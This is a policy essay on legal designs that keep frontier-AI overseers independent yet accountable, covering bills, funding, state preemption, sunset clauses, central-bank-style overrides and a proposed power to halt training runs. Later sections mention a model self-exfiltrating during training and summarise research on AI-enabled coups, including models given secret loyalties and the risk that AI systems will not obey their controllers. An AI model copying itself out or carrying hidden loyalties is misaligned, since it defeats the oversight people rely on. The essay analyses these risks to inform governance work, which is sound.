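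A government that prefers to do nothing is harder to deal with. If an IVO warned of an imminent catastrophe, the secretary would have to receive the warning but would not have to issue an order. State attorneys general could ask for the reports and sue a developer for up to $1 million a day. But the bill applies those penalties to failures such as refusing an IVO access or hiding its report, not to running a model the IVO considers dangerous. The US attorney general could also suspend a state's case by suing over the same violations.

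Outside auditors could still inform the public. Wilf-Townsend hopes they can help people judge the executive branch's claims, and in June an auditor who already knew Anthropic's models might have been able to say how serious the jailbreak was. But the public would have to trust the auditor, and it might not trust one that Anthropic had chosen and paid.

The Gujarat results also suggest that publicity may not be enough. Pollution fell mainly at the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

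## Legislation, secure funding and several overseers at once

An auditor's warning is most useful when a public body can act on it. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the testing center, but it has no basis in statute. Congress could establish the center by law and give it steadier funding. State and foreign overseers could also continue their work when federal officials lose interest. Unlike a fixed term, these protections can last even if everyone in charge is dismissed.

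### Three bills in the House

Putting the center into law has support in both parties and in the White House. MeriTalk reported that Rep. Jay Obernolte told a House hearing it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed. But Kratsios wanted the center to concentrate on standards, and Congress could write a narrow role into law as easily as a broad one.

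The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the center inside NIST, where it already is. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, would also have the center license private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's audit provisions in July, instead gives the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act, as introduced | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
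|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A director whom the Commerce Department appoints | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints |
| Publication | The director may publish model tests | Summaries of audit findings required, tests of individual models not | Developers publish redacted audits |
| Yearly money | Up to $20 million | Up to $100 million, plus fees | No sum authorised, limited fees |
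| State laws | No override | Overrides laws on model development | Overrides laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | After five years | After three years | None in the sponsor's summary |
| Status | Cleared committee in June | Never introduced as one bill | In committee in September |

The House Science Committee approved the first bill by 29 votes to 0, after replacing the introduced text with a substitute, so some details may have changed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Transformer judged that the Great American AI Act draft had almost no chance in this Congress because its override of state laws was too broad for most Democrats. According to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), the Democratic congressman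 Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote on that act in late August.

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold both chambers, which Smith thinks could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Trump could still veto one he disliked.

### What a statute would stop a president from doing

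If the AI Security and Innovation Act became law, no president could abolish the center or formally move it out of NIST by executive order. The director would have to evaluate frontier systems from American developers as well as from foreign adversaries. Including American developers would matter, because the center's recent published evaluations of individual models have all concerned Chinese ones. The director could also join any White House process on AI policy and send advice directly to the National Security Council. These powers would have given the center a place in the June 2026 discussions about Mythos, though nobody would have had to take its advice.

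The bill does much less to protect the center's judgment. Neither it nor the Great American AI Act draft sets a term for the director or limits dismissal. The director decides what counts as a "covered frontier system", so a compliant director could define the term narrowly enough to exclude an awkward model. Publishing evaluations is optional. Officials who wanted to repeat the June halt would formally need the director's cooperation, but the commerce secretary could replace a director who refused.

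Congress could close much of this gap by writing a fixed publication deadline into the law. A precise duty is also easier to enforce. In a 2004 case about federal land, the Supreme Court held that judges can order an agency to act only when the law requires a specific step. If someone had the right to sue, a court could order the center to release an overdue report, but it could hardly order the center to evaluate models well.

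A publication duty would conflict with the confidentiality clauses in both texts. The center could not publish information a company supplied unless the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These promises make developers more willing to share unreleased models. They might also let a developer block most of a report on its own product, so Congress would need to exempt the main findings from the consent requirement.

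A president can also hollow out a body established by law. Congress wrote the US Agency for International Development into statute in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes, removed nearly all its staff and moved what was left into the State Department, without an act of Congress. A small testing center with few allies outside Washington would be easier to dismantle. It still seems realistic to expect, as Transformer does, that a law would help the center recruit, because good engineers are more likely to join a body they expect to last.

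### Appropriations, authorisations and fees

By Transformer's count, Britain's institute has almost six times the center's $15 million for 2026, or a little under $90 million. On those figures, the $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the center's budget by a third, but to less than a quarter of the British institute's. The $100 million in the draft Great American AI Act would put the center slightly ahead.

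Those sums are authorisations, which permit Congress to spend money but do not provide any. A separate appropriations act must provide the money, usually every year, and it can provide less than the authorised amount or nothing. A multi-year authorisation therefore helps mainly by giving the center's supporters a figure to cite. In June some members of the Science Committee wanted a higher figure, but House rules blocked any amendment above the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the Science Committee's Republican chairman said the amount should perhaps be higher still.

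A president can also decline to spend money that Congress has appropriated. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration keep withholding about $4 billion in foreign aid just before the authority to spend it expired. The Great American AI Act draft would weaken this tactic against the center by keeping its money available until spent, so a later administration could use funds that an earlier one had withheld.

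Fees are more secure. The draft would let the center charge licensed auditors and large developers for the cost of overseeing them and spend the income without waiting for Congress, so neither a hostile appropriations committee nor a failure to pass a budget could cut off that income. But the director would set the fees, capped at the center's costs, so a director who wanted a smaller center could charge less.

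Fees also give the industry some influence. The US drug regulator collects them under a law that Congress must renew every five years, and before each renewal the regulator negotiates with drug companies over how quickly it will review their products. The companies want faster reviews, and the regulator needs the money. An AI center would negotiate with far fewer companies, each much richer than the center. A fee fixed by formula in the statute would leave less to bargain over than one the director set.

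British governments usually plan departmental budgets several years ahead, which gives the institute more time to plan than its American counterpart has. But no law guarantees this funding. The institute is part of a government department, and ministers with a majority in Parliament could cut its budget whenever they chose.

### The consumer finance bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to police lenders, and tried to protect its funding from later Congresses. Each quarter the bureau's director asks the Federal Reserve for what the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Fed has to pay. Lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that only Congress may appropriate public money. The Supreme Court rejected their argument 7–2 in 2024, holding that a law is an appropriation if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for spending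 it. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably lawfully fund an AI overseer through fees or transfers.

But the bureau gets the money only if its director asks for it, and another Supreme Court ruling, in 2020, lets the president dismiss the director at will. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, whom Biden had appointed, and soon put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, ordered staff to stop nearly all their work and closed the headquarters. In April the bureau tried to dismiss almost 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees.

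Congress then lowered the cap by nearly half in July. Republicans used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. This was not improper, since they had openly opposed the bureau's funding for years, but the procedure makes permanent funding easier to cut than most other parts of a statute.

The courts slowed the dismantling without settling whether it was lawful:

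- **March 2025.** Judge Amy Berman Jackson, a federal trial judge in Washington, ordered the administration to keep the bureau running, because only Congress could close it.
- **August 2025.** Two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel ruled that she had lacked the power to do so. They held that employees had to take the loss of their jobs through other channels, and that the other plaintiffs had no final decision to challenge.
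- **December 2025.** The full appeals court set the panel's ruling aside and agreed to rehear the case.

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had offered a new reason for the bureau not to request money. The 2010 law lets the bureau draw on the Fed's "combined earnings". The department took that to mean profits, and the Fed had been making losses since 2022. Jackson rejected that reading on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million.

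An AI overseer's funding should therefore not depend on a request from its director. A law could fix the sum, adjust it for inflation and have the Treasury pay it automatically. The bureau's history also supports writing specific duties into the statute. The 2010 act requires the bureau to collect and answer consumer complaints, among other duties, so Jackson could identify obligations that an empty office would breach. If a law required an AI center only to "measure risks", a judge would find it much harder to identify a breach.

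### Overlapping overseers

Since January 2026, California's law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has added its audit requirement. The European Union's AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe, and Britain's institute tests American models by agreement with the companies.

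Overlap between overseers has already helped. After the US center stopped publishing model assessments, developers' safety documents still described weaknesses that British testers had found. Trump could not dismiss the people responsible in either London or Sacramento.

Having several overseers lowers the risk that none is working, but by much less if a single shock can disable them all. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three overseers has a 30 percent chance of being out of action in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.3³, or about 3 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a shared shock that disables all of them, such as a trade threat or an industry campaign, the risk rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12 percent.

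A single shock could plausibly affect several overseers at once. Democratic legislatures passed all three state laws, so the states guard better against a Republican administration's retreat than against an error Democrats share. The British institute depends on American companies' consent and the American government's tolerance. Another export order like the one of June 2026, with no exemption for allied governments, would shut out British testers when an independent opinion was most useful.

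The overseers also do different jobs. The British institute can find a dangerous flaw but can't order anyone to fix it. California receives incident reports but has no laboratory like the institute's. The European Commission can fine a developer or restrict a model, but only on the European market. If the US center stopped testing, the other overseers would replace only part of its work, and they would not have its access to American classified information.

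Overlapping oversight has drawbacks. A developer usually has 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in New York, and may have to describe the same event differently to each state. The largest companies can handle the paperwork, and most small ones fall below the thresholds. Security is a more serious concern, because each additional tester with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone could steal it. Each overseer may also assume that another has checked.

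### How independent the European overseers are

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, and the AI Act gives the Commission the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The office's staff therefore work for a political body. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and they stay in office when a member state's government changes. A new Commission takes office every five years, after the European elections.

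The weak point is that the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, whose government dislikes European rules on American technology companies. In September 2025 the Commission held back a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner objected, while a tariff agreement was still at stake. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Officials enforcing the AI Act could face the same internal objection, and a few days' delay in acting on an already dangerous model would be more serious than a late fine.

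That November the Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards that the rules relied on were also late, so the proposal is weak evidence that the Commission gave in to lobbying. The proposal did not postpone the duties of frontier developers.

The EU's many national authorities are only a limited backup to the Commission. They supervise many uses of AI, but the Commission alone enforces the duties that apply to general-purpose models. If it declined to act against a frontier developer, a French or German regulator could not step in under those provisions. The act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Their alerts can make inaction more embarrassing, but they can't order a test or a fine. The EU's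 frontier oversight is therefore vulnerable to the Commission's own bargaining, even though it is well protected from any one national election.

### Federal preemption of state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, and Congress can bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. A president can't preempt state laws alone, though in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but a weaker one for having only one overseer.

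The draft Great American AI Act would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but would spare general laws and rules on how people use AI once it is available. The law firm DLA Piper thought this could override the California, New York and Illinois laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the effect as making those laws national, and pointed out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal duties, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure".

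That claim is only partly right. Fifty potential enforcers would make violations less likely to go unpunished under a passive Justice Department. But the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and license the auditors, and if it set undemanding standards, the states would have little to enforce. Trahan's office cites the Clean Air Act as a model of shared authority, but state authority under that law has shifted with control of the federal government. The law lets California set stricter vehicle standards only with federal permission. The first Trump administration withdrew part of that permission in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress and Trump revoked three further permissions in 2025.

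The FRONTIER Act's override of state law is narrower, covering catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as a ban on "new substantive obligations" but also says it targets the three existing state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wants critical changes to the bill, partly because of this clause.

The greater danger is that the bill bars state laws but does little to build the federal office that would replace them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. The bill authorises no appropriation and no special hiring powers, and it never mentions the existing center. An administration that disliked oversight could leave the office nearly empty while the bar on state laws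 stayed in force. Nobody would then carry out the oversight that Congress had voted to increase.

The Institute for Law & AI favours a bill like the Great American AI Act with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Congress could also make preemption conditional, suspending state duties only while the federal overseer had a confirmed head, a minimum budget and up-to-date rules. If any of these lapsed, the state duties would revive automatically. A president who let the federal office decay would then return power to California and New York. Developers that wanted a single national standard would have a reason to defend the office's budget.

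### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Trahan's office defends the draft's clause as a way of "forcing Congress to remain engaged". That is attractive because AI changes fast. A threshold based on computing power, for example, may be of little use within three years.

The drawback of a sunset clause is that supporters of oversight have to pass a new law to keep it, whereas opponents would otherwise have to pass one to repeal it. Passing either law takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. With a sunset, either chamber can therefore end oversight by not acting, and the president can end it with a veto.

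Even popular programmes lapse this way. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that inspected chemical plants' defences against terrorists. A single senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing the extension without a full debate, and the programme expired within days. In autumn 2025 a law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks. The draft Great American AI Act would renew that law.

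The draft FRONTIER Act's expiry date is useful because it would give companies and safety advocates a reason to bargain. The center's legal basis, the developers' duties and the main override of state laws would all end three years after enactment. If Congress did nothing, states could again enforce any of those laws they had not repealed. Companies that wanted to keep the override and safety advocates who wanted to keep the federal duties would therefore need each other's support in Congress. Removing the expiry date would remove that reason to bargain, and keeping it for the duties but not for the override would be worse.

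Congress could get most of the benefit of a sunset without letting the law lapse. It could order an outside review every three years and guarantee a vote on the results, but keep the law in force until a replacement passes. If members insist on an expiry date, they could at least choose one well away from an election. The AI Security and Innovation Act, for example, would reach the end of its five years during the 2032 presidential campaign if it became law in the autumn of 2027.

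## Keeping an insulated overseer answerable to voters

An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a law, but the overseer may make decisions for years before then. Voters need a way to find out about those decisions and to get badly wrong ones reversed.

### Accountability without daily control

Control means telling a body what to do, whereas accountability means that the body must explain what it did to someone who can question it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in roughly this way in 2007. No minister may tell judges how to decide a case, for example, but judges give written reasons and a higher court can overturn their decisions.

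Explanations achieve little without consequences. Karpf (2026) made this objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when Dario Amodei compared the outside evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, but no such penalties apply to companies that ignore private evaluators.

The legislature's most basic tool is the goal it sets for the overseer, and that goal works best when missing it automatically triggers a consequence. In Britain, the finance minister restates the Bank of England's inflation target every year. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the Bank is doing about it. Mervyn King wrote the first in April 2007. An AI overseer could have to write a similar letter after every serious accident involving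 a model it had cleared. It should have to write one for false alarms too, or its officials will learn that they get into trouble only for being lenient.

Legislators can question officials at hearings, in closed session if the evidence is secret. But the majority party decides whom to summon, and it may not want to embarrass a president from its own party. When Ro Khanna asked about the US testing center's missing reports in August 2026, he was in the minority and could only write a letter. Giving the minority the right to summon the overseer's head once or twice a year would improve oversight with little added burden.

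Courts are better at stopping an agency than at making it act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's refusal to enforce a law. If the government blocks a model, its developer can sue at once, but people endangered by a model the government ignores usually can't. An overseer that answered only to courts would therefore have a reason to be lenient.

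Outside evaluation can correct this, because a reviewer can look at the cases where nothing happened. In 2023, three experts reviewed Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank, and Parliament later gave decisions on interest rates to a new specialist board. Reviewers of an AI overseer could also open the sealed evidence from old decisions, once it could no longer help an attacker.

Unlike these tools, a published override lets an elected government change an independent body's decision before it does damage. The government can overrule the body only through a formal, public order that gives its reasons.

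### The overrides in Australia, Canada and Britain

A Labor government introduced Australia's override in 1945, and a Liberal government kept it when it created the Reserve Bank in 1959, according to CPSA's *Section 11 keeps the Reserve Bank's economic wizardry in check*. Under section 11 of the bank's governing act, the treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree, according to the older text in AustLII's *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its view. The government may then set the policy by formal order, but it must tell the board that it accepts responsibility for the result. Both houses of Parliament receive the order and each side's account of the disagreement.

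Canada's version grew out of a scandal. In the late 1950s the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, kept money tight while unemployment was high, and he attacked the government's economic policy in speeches. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, had told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, so it was unclear who was accountable for it. In May 1961, seven months before Coyne's term ended, Fleming asked him to resign, and he refused. The House of Commons then passed a government bill declaring his post vacant, but the Senate heard Coyne's side and rejected the bill. He resigned the same day.

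His successor, Louis Rasminsky, said when he took the job that the bank would run monetary policy, but that the government could give the governor a directive if it disagreed strongly enough. He added that a governor who couldn't carry out the directive in good conscience should resign. Parliament put the directive power into law in 1967. Before issuing a directive, the minister must consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval. The directive must be in writing, in specific terms and for a stated period, and the government must publish it immediately.

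The British power is the narrowest. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may give the Bank directions on monetary policy only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order giving them lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. Long parliamentary breaks don't count toward the 28 days.

No government has used any of the three.

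### Why governments leave them alone

A minister who uses an override takes the blame for whatever follows, with the experts' objections in print. In Canada the governor would probably resign as well, and investors in all three countries would probably demand higher interest rates. An Australian episode suggests these consequences deter ministers. In 2024 the Greens wanted lower interest rates and pressed Treasurer Jim Chalmers to use section 11. He refused, though mortgage costs were hurting his party and an election was months away.

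Chalmers had tried to abolish the power, as the 2023 reviewers recommended. The Australia Institute's *submission to RBA reform bill* (2024) replied that an override does not reduce the bank's independence, because it mainly brings disputes into the open. Coalition senators also opposed abolition in Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, while saying that they supported the bank's independence. The section was still in the act in March 2025 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

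But governments may also leave such a power unused because they can get their way by other means. In 1946 Britain gave the Treasury a broad power to direct the Bank of England. The Treasury never formally used it either, and didn't need to, because the finance minister made the important decisions on interest rates until 1997. Canadian ministers could also wait for a governor's term to end. In 1993 a new Liberal government and Governor John Crow couldn't agree, and his deputy took over when his term ran out a few weeks later.

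India shows how a badly written override can add to private pressure. Its government may direct the central bank in the public interest after consulting the governor, but the law doesn't say when a direction must be published or when it expires. Srinivasa-Raghavan, a columnist at the *Business Standard*, remarked that governments don't have to use such a provision to get their way. In 2018 the government reportedly began consultations under the provision for the first time, during a dispute over bank lending and the central bank's reserves. A nine-hour board meeting on 19 November brought what the Observer Research Foundation's *RBI versus the Government* calls "a semblance of peace". Governor Urjit Patel resigned three weeks later, citing personal reasons, and the government never issued a direction.

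The central banks' record is also an imperfect guide because an interest rate affects everyone, so a minister can't use it to reward one company. Overriding a decision about a particular company is more tempting. Since 1973 Germany's economics minister has been able, after a hearing and with published reasons, to approve a merger that the competition authority has banned, and ministers have done so about ten times. In 2016 Sigmar Gabriel approved a supermarket takeover this way in return for job guarantees. A court suspended his decision because he had held undisclosed talks with the companies, which it thought could suggest bias. Publishing the order allowed the court to examine it but did not stop him from making the deal.

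An AI overseer's most important decisions would concern single companies, so its override would be closer to Germany's than to Australia's.

### A legal power to halt a training run

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. By 30 November he wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier generally. Under the proposal, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".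 Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and "a qualified agency" could lengthen the wait substantially.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the result close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model from being built even if no disaster was imminent. That power would matter a good deal, since a model can do harm inside its developer's network or be stolen before release.

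The proposal leaves open nearly everything that would make the agency answerable. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable because risk assessment is still crude. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Outsiders could check such a limit for favouritism more easily, because chips are easier to count than danger is to measure. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do, which reward developers for making their models safer. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

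Anthropic had already circulated a more cautious draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before stopping a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and at least $1 billion in damage or around 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm from halting a model but does not mention the harm from failing to halt it. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws and address some other criticisms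 in later proposals.

Suppose officials halt a training run that uses 100,000 chips, each costing $2.50 an hour. Leaving the chips idle costs $6 million a day, or $84 million for two weeks, and the developer can resume from the last saved copy. If the danger is a $1 billion accident, the halt is worth its cost if it makes the accident at least 8.4 percentage points less likely. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point is enough. These prices are invented, and the estimate leaves out delayed benefits and the advantage to rivals. Even so, the example suggests that a statute should let officials order a short halt on modest evidence but require a much stronger case for a halt of several months, which costs far more.

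A statute built on that reasoning could look like this:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who measures? | The US testing center and an evaluator inside the company, each against danger thresholds that Congress has approved |
| Who orders the halt? | The overseer's director, who may act at once and must decide within 72 hours of either tester's warning; if the director says nothing, the halt begins |
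| How long does it last? | 14 days, then up to 90 in total if a judge finds that the evidence meets the threshold; a further halt needs new test results |
| Who can overrule? | The president, by a signed order published within a day, with the testers' conclusions attached |
| Can the president halt a run without a tester's warning? | Yes, for seven days, and only once on the same evidence |
| What is public when the evidence is secret? | The company, the type of danger, the threshold, the dates and whether the testers agreed |

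Proposals for private auditors already make this split between measuring and deciding. After *Slaughter* the president could dismiss the director at will, so the rules govern the decision more than the person making it. A new director could lift a halt, but only by publishing the same kind of reasons.

Britain's requirement for parliamentary approval would be hard to adopt in the United States, where a judge is the more practical check. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't change legal rights by a vote of its chambers alone, so a resolution extending a halt would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

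Congress could handle secret evidence the way the court that approves intelligence surveillance does. Since 2015 that court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearance to argue against the government's position. Such a lawyer could see how an attack works and contest the halt without revealing the method to anyone else. The full record should become public once developers have fixed the flaw, or after two years unless the judge agrees to keep it sealed. Otherwise critics will have to sue to learn what the rules are. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics group has already sued the Trump administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

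### Three governments and the same statute

Under Anthropic's October draft, a government that wants no halts could just never go to court. The statute sketched above would make it sign a refusal within three days of a warning, next to the names of the testers who disagreed. That wouldn't stop the training run, but voters would know whom to blame if something went wrong.

The government could best avoid accountability by preventing the warning. It could replace the testing center's leaders or license only undemanding evaluators, and no publication rule applies to a test that nobody ran. State laws are the main protection left. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed in most areas, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly supports this position. The Senate negotiators' draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington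 block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would give the federal government the power to block unsafe models but override state AI laws. If the government never used that power, voters would be less protected than before.

These rules would make it harder for a government to target one company. The government would need a tester's warning to halt a model for more than a week, and a judge could ask why it had not halted a rival's model with the same test results. In June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "went dark" for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Under these rules, the order that shut them down would have ended after seven days unless a tester had backed it.

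But the government could use another power instead, as it did with procurement law in March and export controls in June. Anthropic's draft addresses this by forbidding every other federal agency to suspend a model, which is understandable after the company's experiences in 2026. But such a broad ban also removes the backup if the Commerce Department fails to act or is captured. A narrower rule would let other agencies act, but require any order that effectively halts a model to follow the same timetable and publication rules.

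The statute has to allow fast action in an emergency. If evaluators found on a Saturday that a model in training had begun copying itself to outside computers, the director could stop the run that afternoon and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would first have to hear a detailed case. If the danger met none of the thresholds because nobody had foreseen it, the president could still act under the seven-day power.

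A vindictive president would also use that power, and no wording can allow an honest president to use it while preventing a vindictive one. The law can, however, deter abuse of the week and make it hard to extend. Renewable emergency powers have a bad record in this respect. American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades.

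A halt also isn't always the right response, because it does nothing about copies that have already escaped, and an official whose only remedy is drastic may wait too long to use it. Rasser argues for options between doing nothing and a shutdown. For a model in training, an overseer could cut its network connections or forbid the developer to use it for research while tests continue. These milder orders would still need published reasons and an expiry date, since a government could also use them to harass a company quietly. Amodei's waiting period would need the same safeguards, because an agency that may lengthen the 90 days "substantially" with no upper limit could turn a delay into a ban.

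The new Congress may take up some of this in 2027, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House may be unenthusiastic about a bill. Amodei's plan has few supporters elsewhere either, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### When the overseer itself becomes too powerful

A government could misuse the overseer, but an overseer with enough power over AI could also threaten the government, or help a few people inside it escape every other check on their power.

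In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could help people seize power. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers, police and officials, to cooperate, and some refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer willing humans. The report identifies three things that raise the risk. AI systems may be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to its rules. They may have secret loyalties that someone gave them during training. Or a few people may have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as planning, weapons design or hacking.

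An overseer could make each of these worse. If it had staff inside every developer, they would see the strongest models before anyone else. If it also certified that models had no secret loyalties, a corrupt overseer could vouch for a model it had helped to tamper with. And if it could halt any training run it chose, it could time its orders to stop four of five developers near the frontier and give the fifth a lead that voters had not approved.

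The report's recommendations include rules against AI systems helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions so that each can watch the others. For an overseer, this means having the power to stop models but not to run them for its own purposes. Where possible, a halt should apply to every model above a given capability rather than to a named company. A second tester that answers to someone else, such as Congress, should repeat the most important checks. The overseer should also log every use its staff make of a developer's unreleased models and give the second tester access to the log.

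The strongest disagreement is over whether central control of AI would reduce the danger or add to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would and should take charge of the most advanced AI. He trusted a chain of command under constitutional checks more than the head of a private company. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively opposed centralization in an essay that December, mainly because a single project would have no rivals to restrain it. Aschenbrenner's argument has some force against leaving everything to the companies, since voters can't remove a chief executive. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that they specified no enforcement and no role for government. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on courts, legislators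 and officials being able to say no to a president, and the main risk in the coup report is that AI would make their consent unnecessary.

Spreading access, like using several testers, makes theft easier, so this safeguard against a coup could help terrorists. The report also assumes that AI systems will do what their controllers want. People who doubt that will worry more about the systems than about the humans giving them orders, and may accept a more powerful overseer if it can stop a run in time. They still have reason to want the logs and the second tester, because an overseer that nobody can inspect might miss a dangerous model as easily as misuse one.
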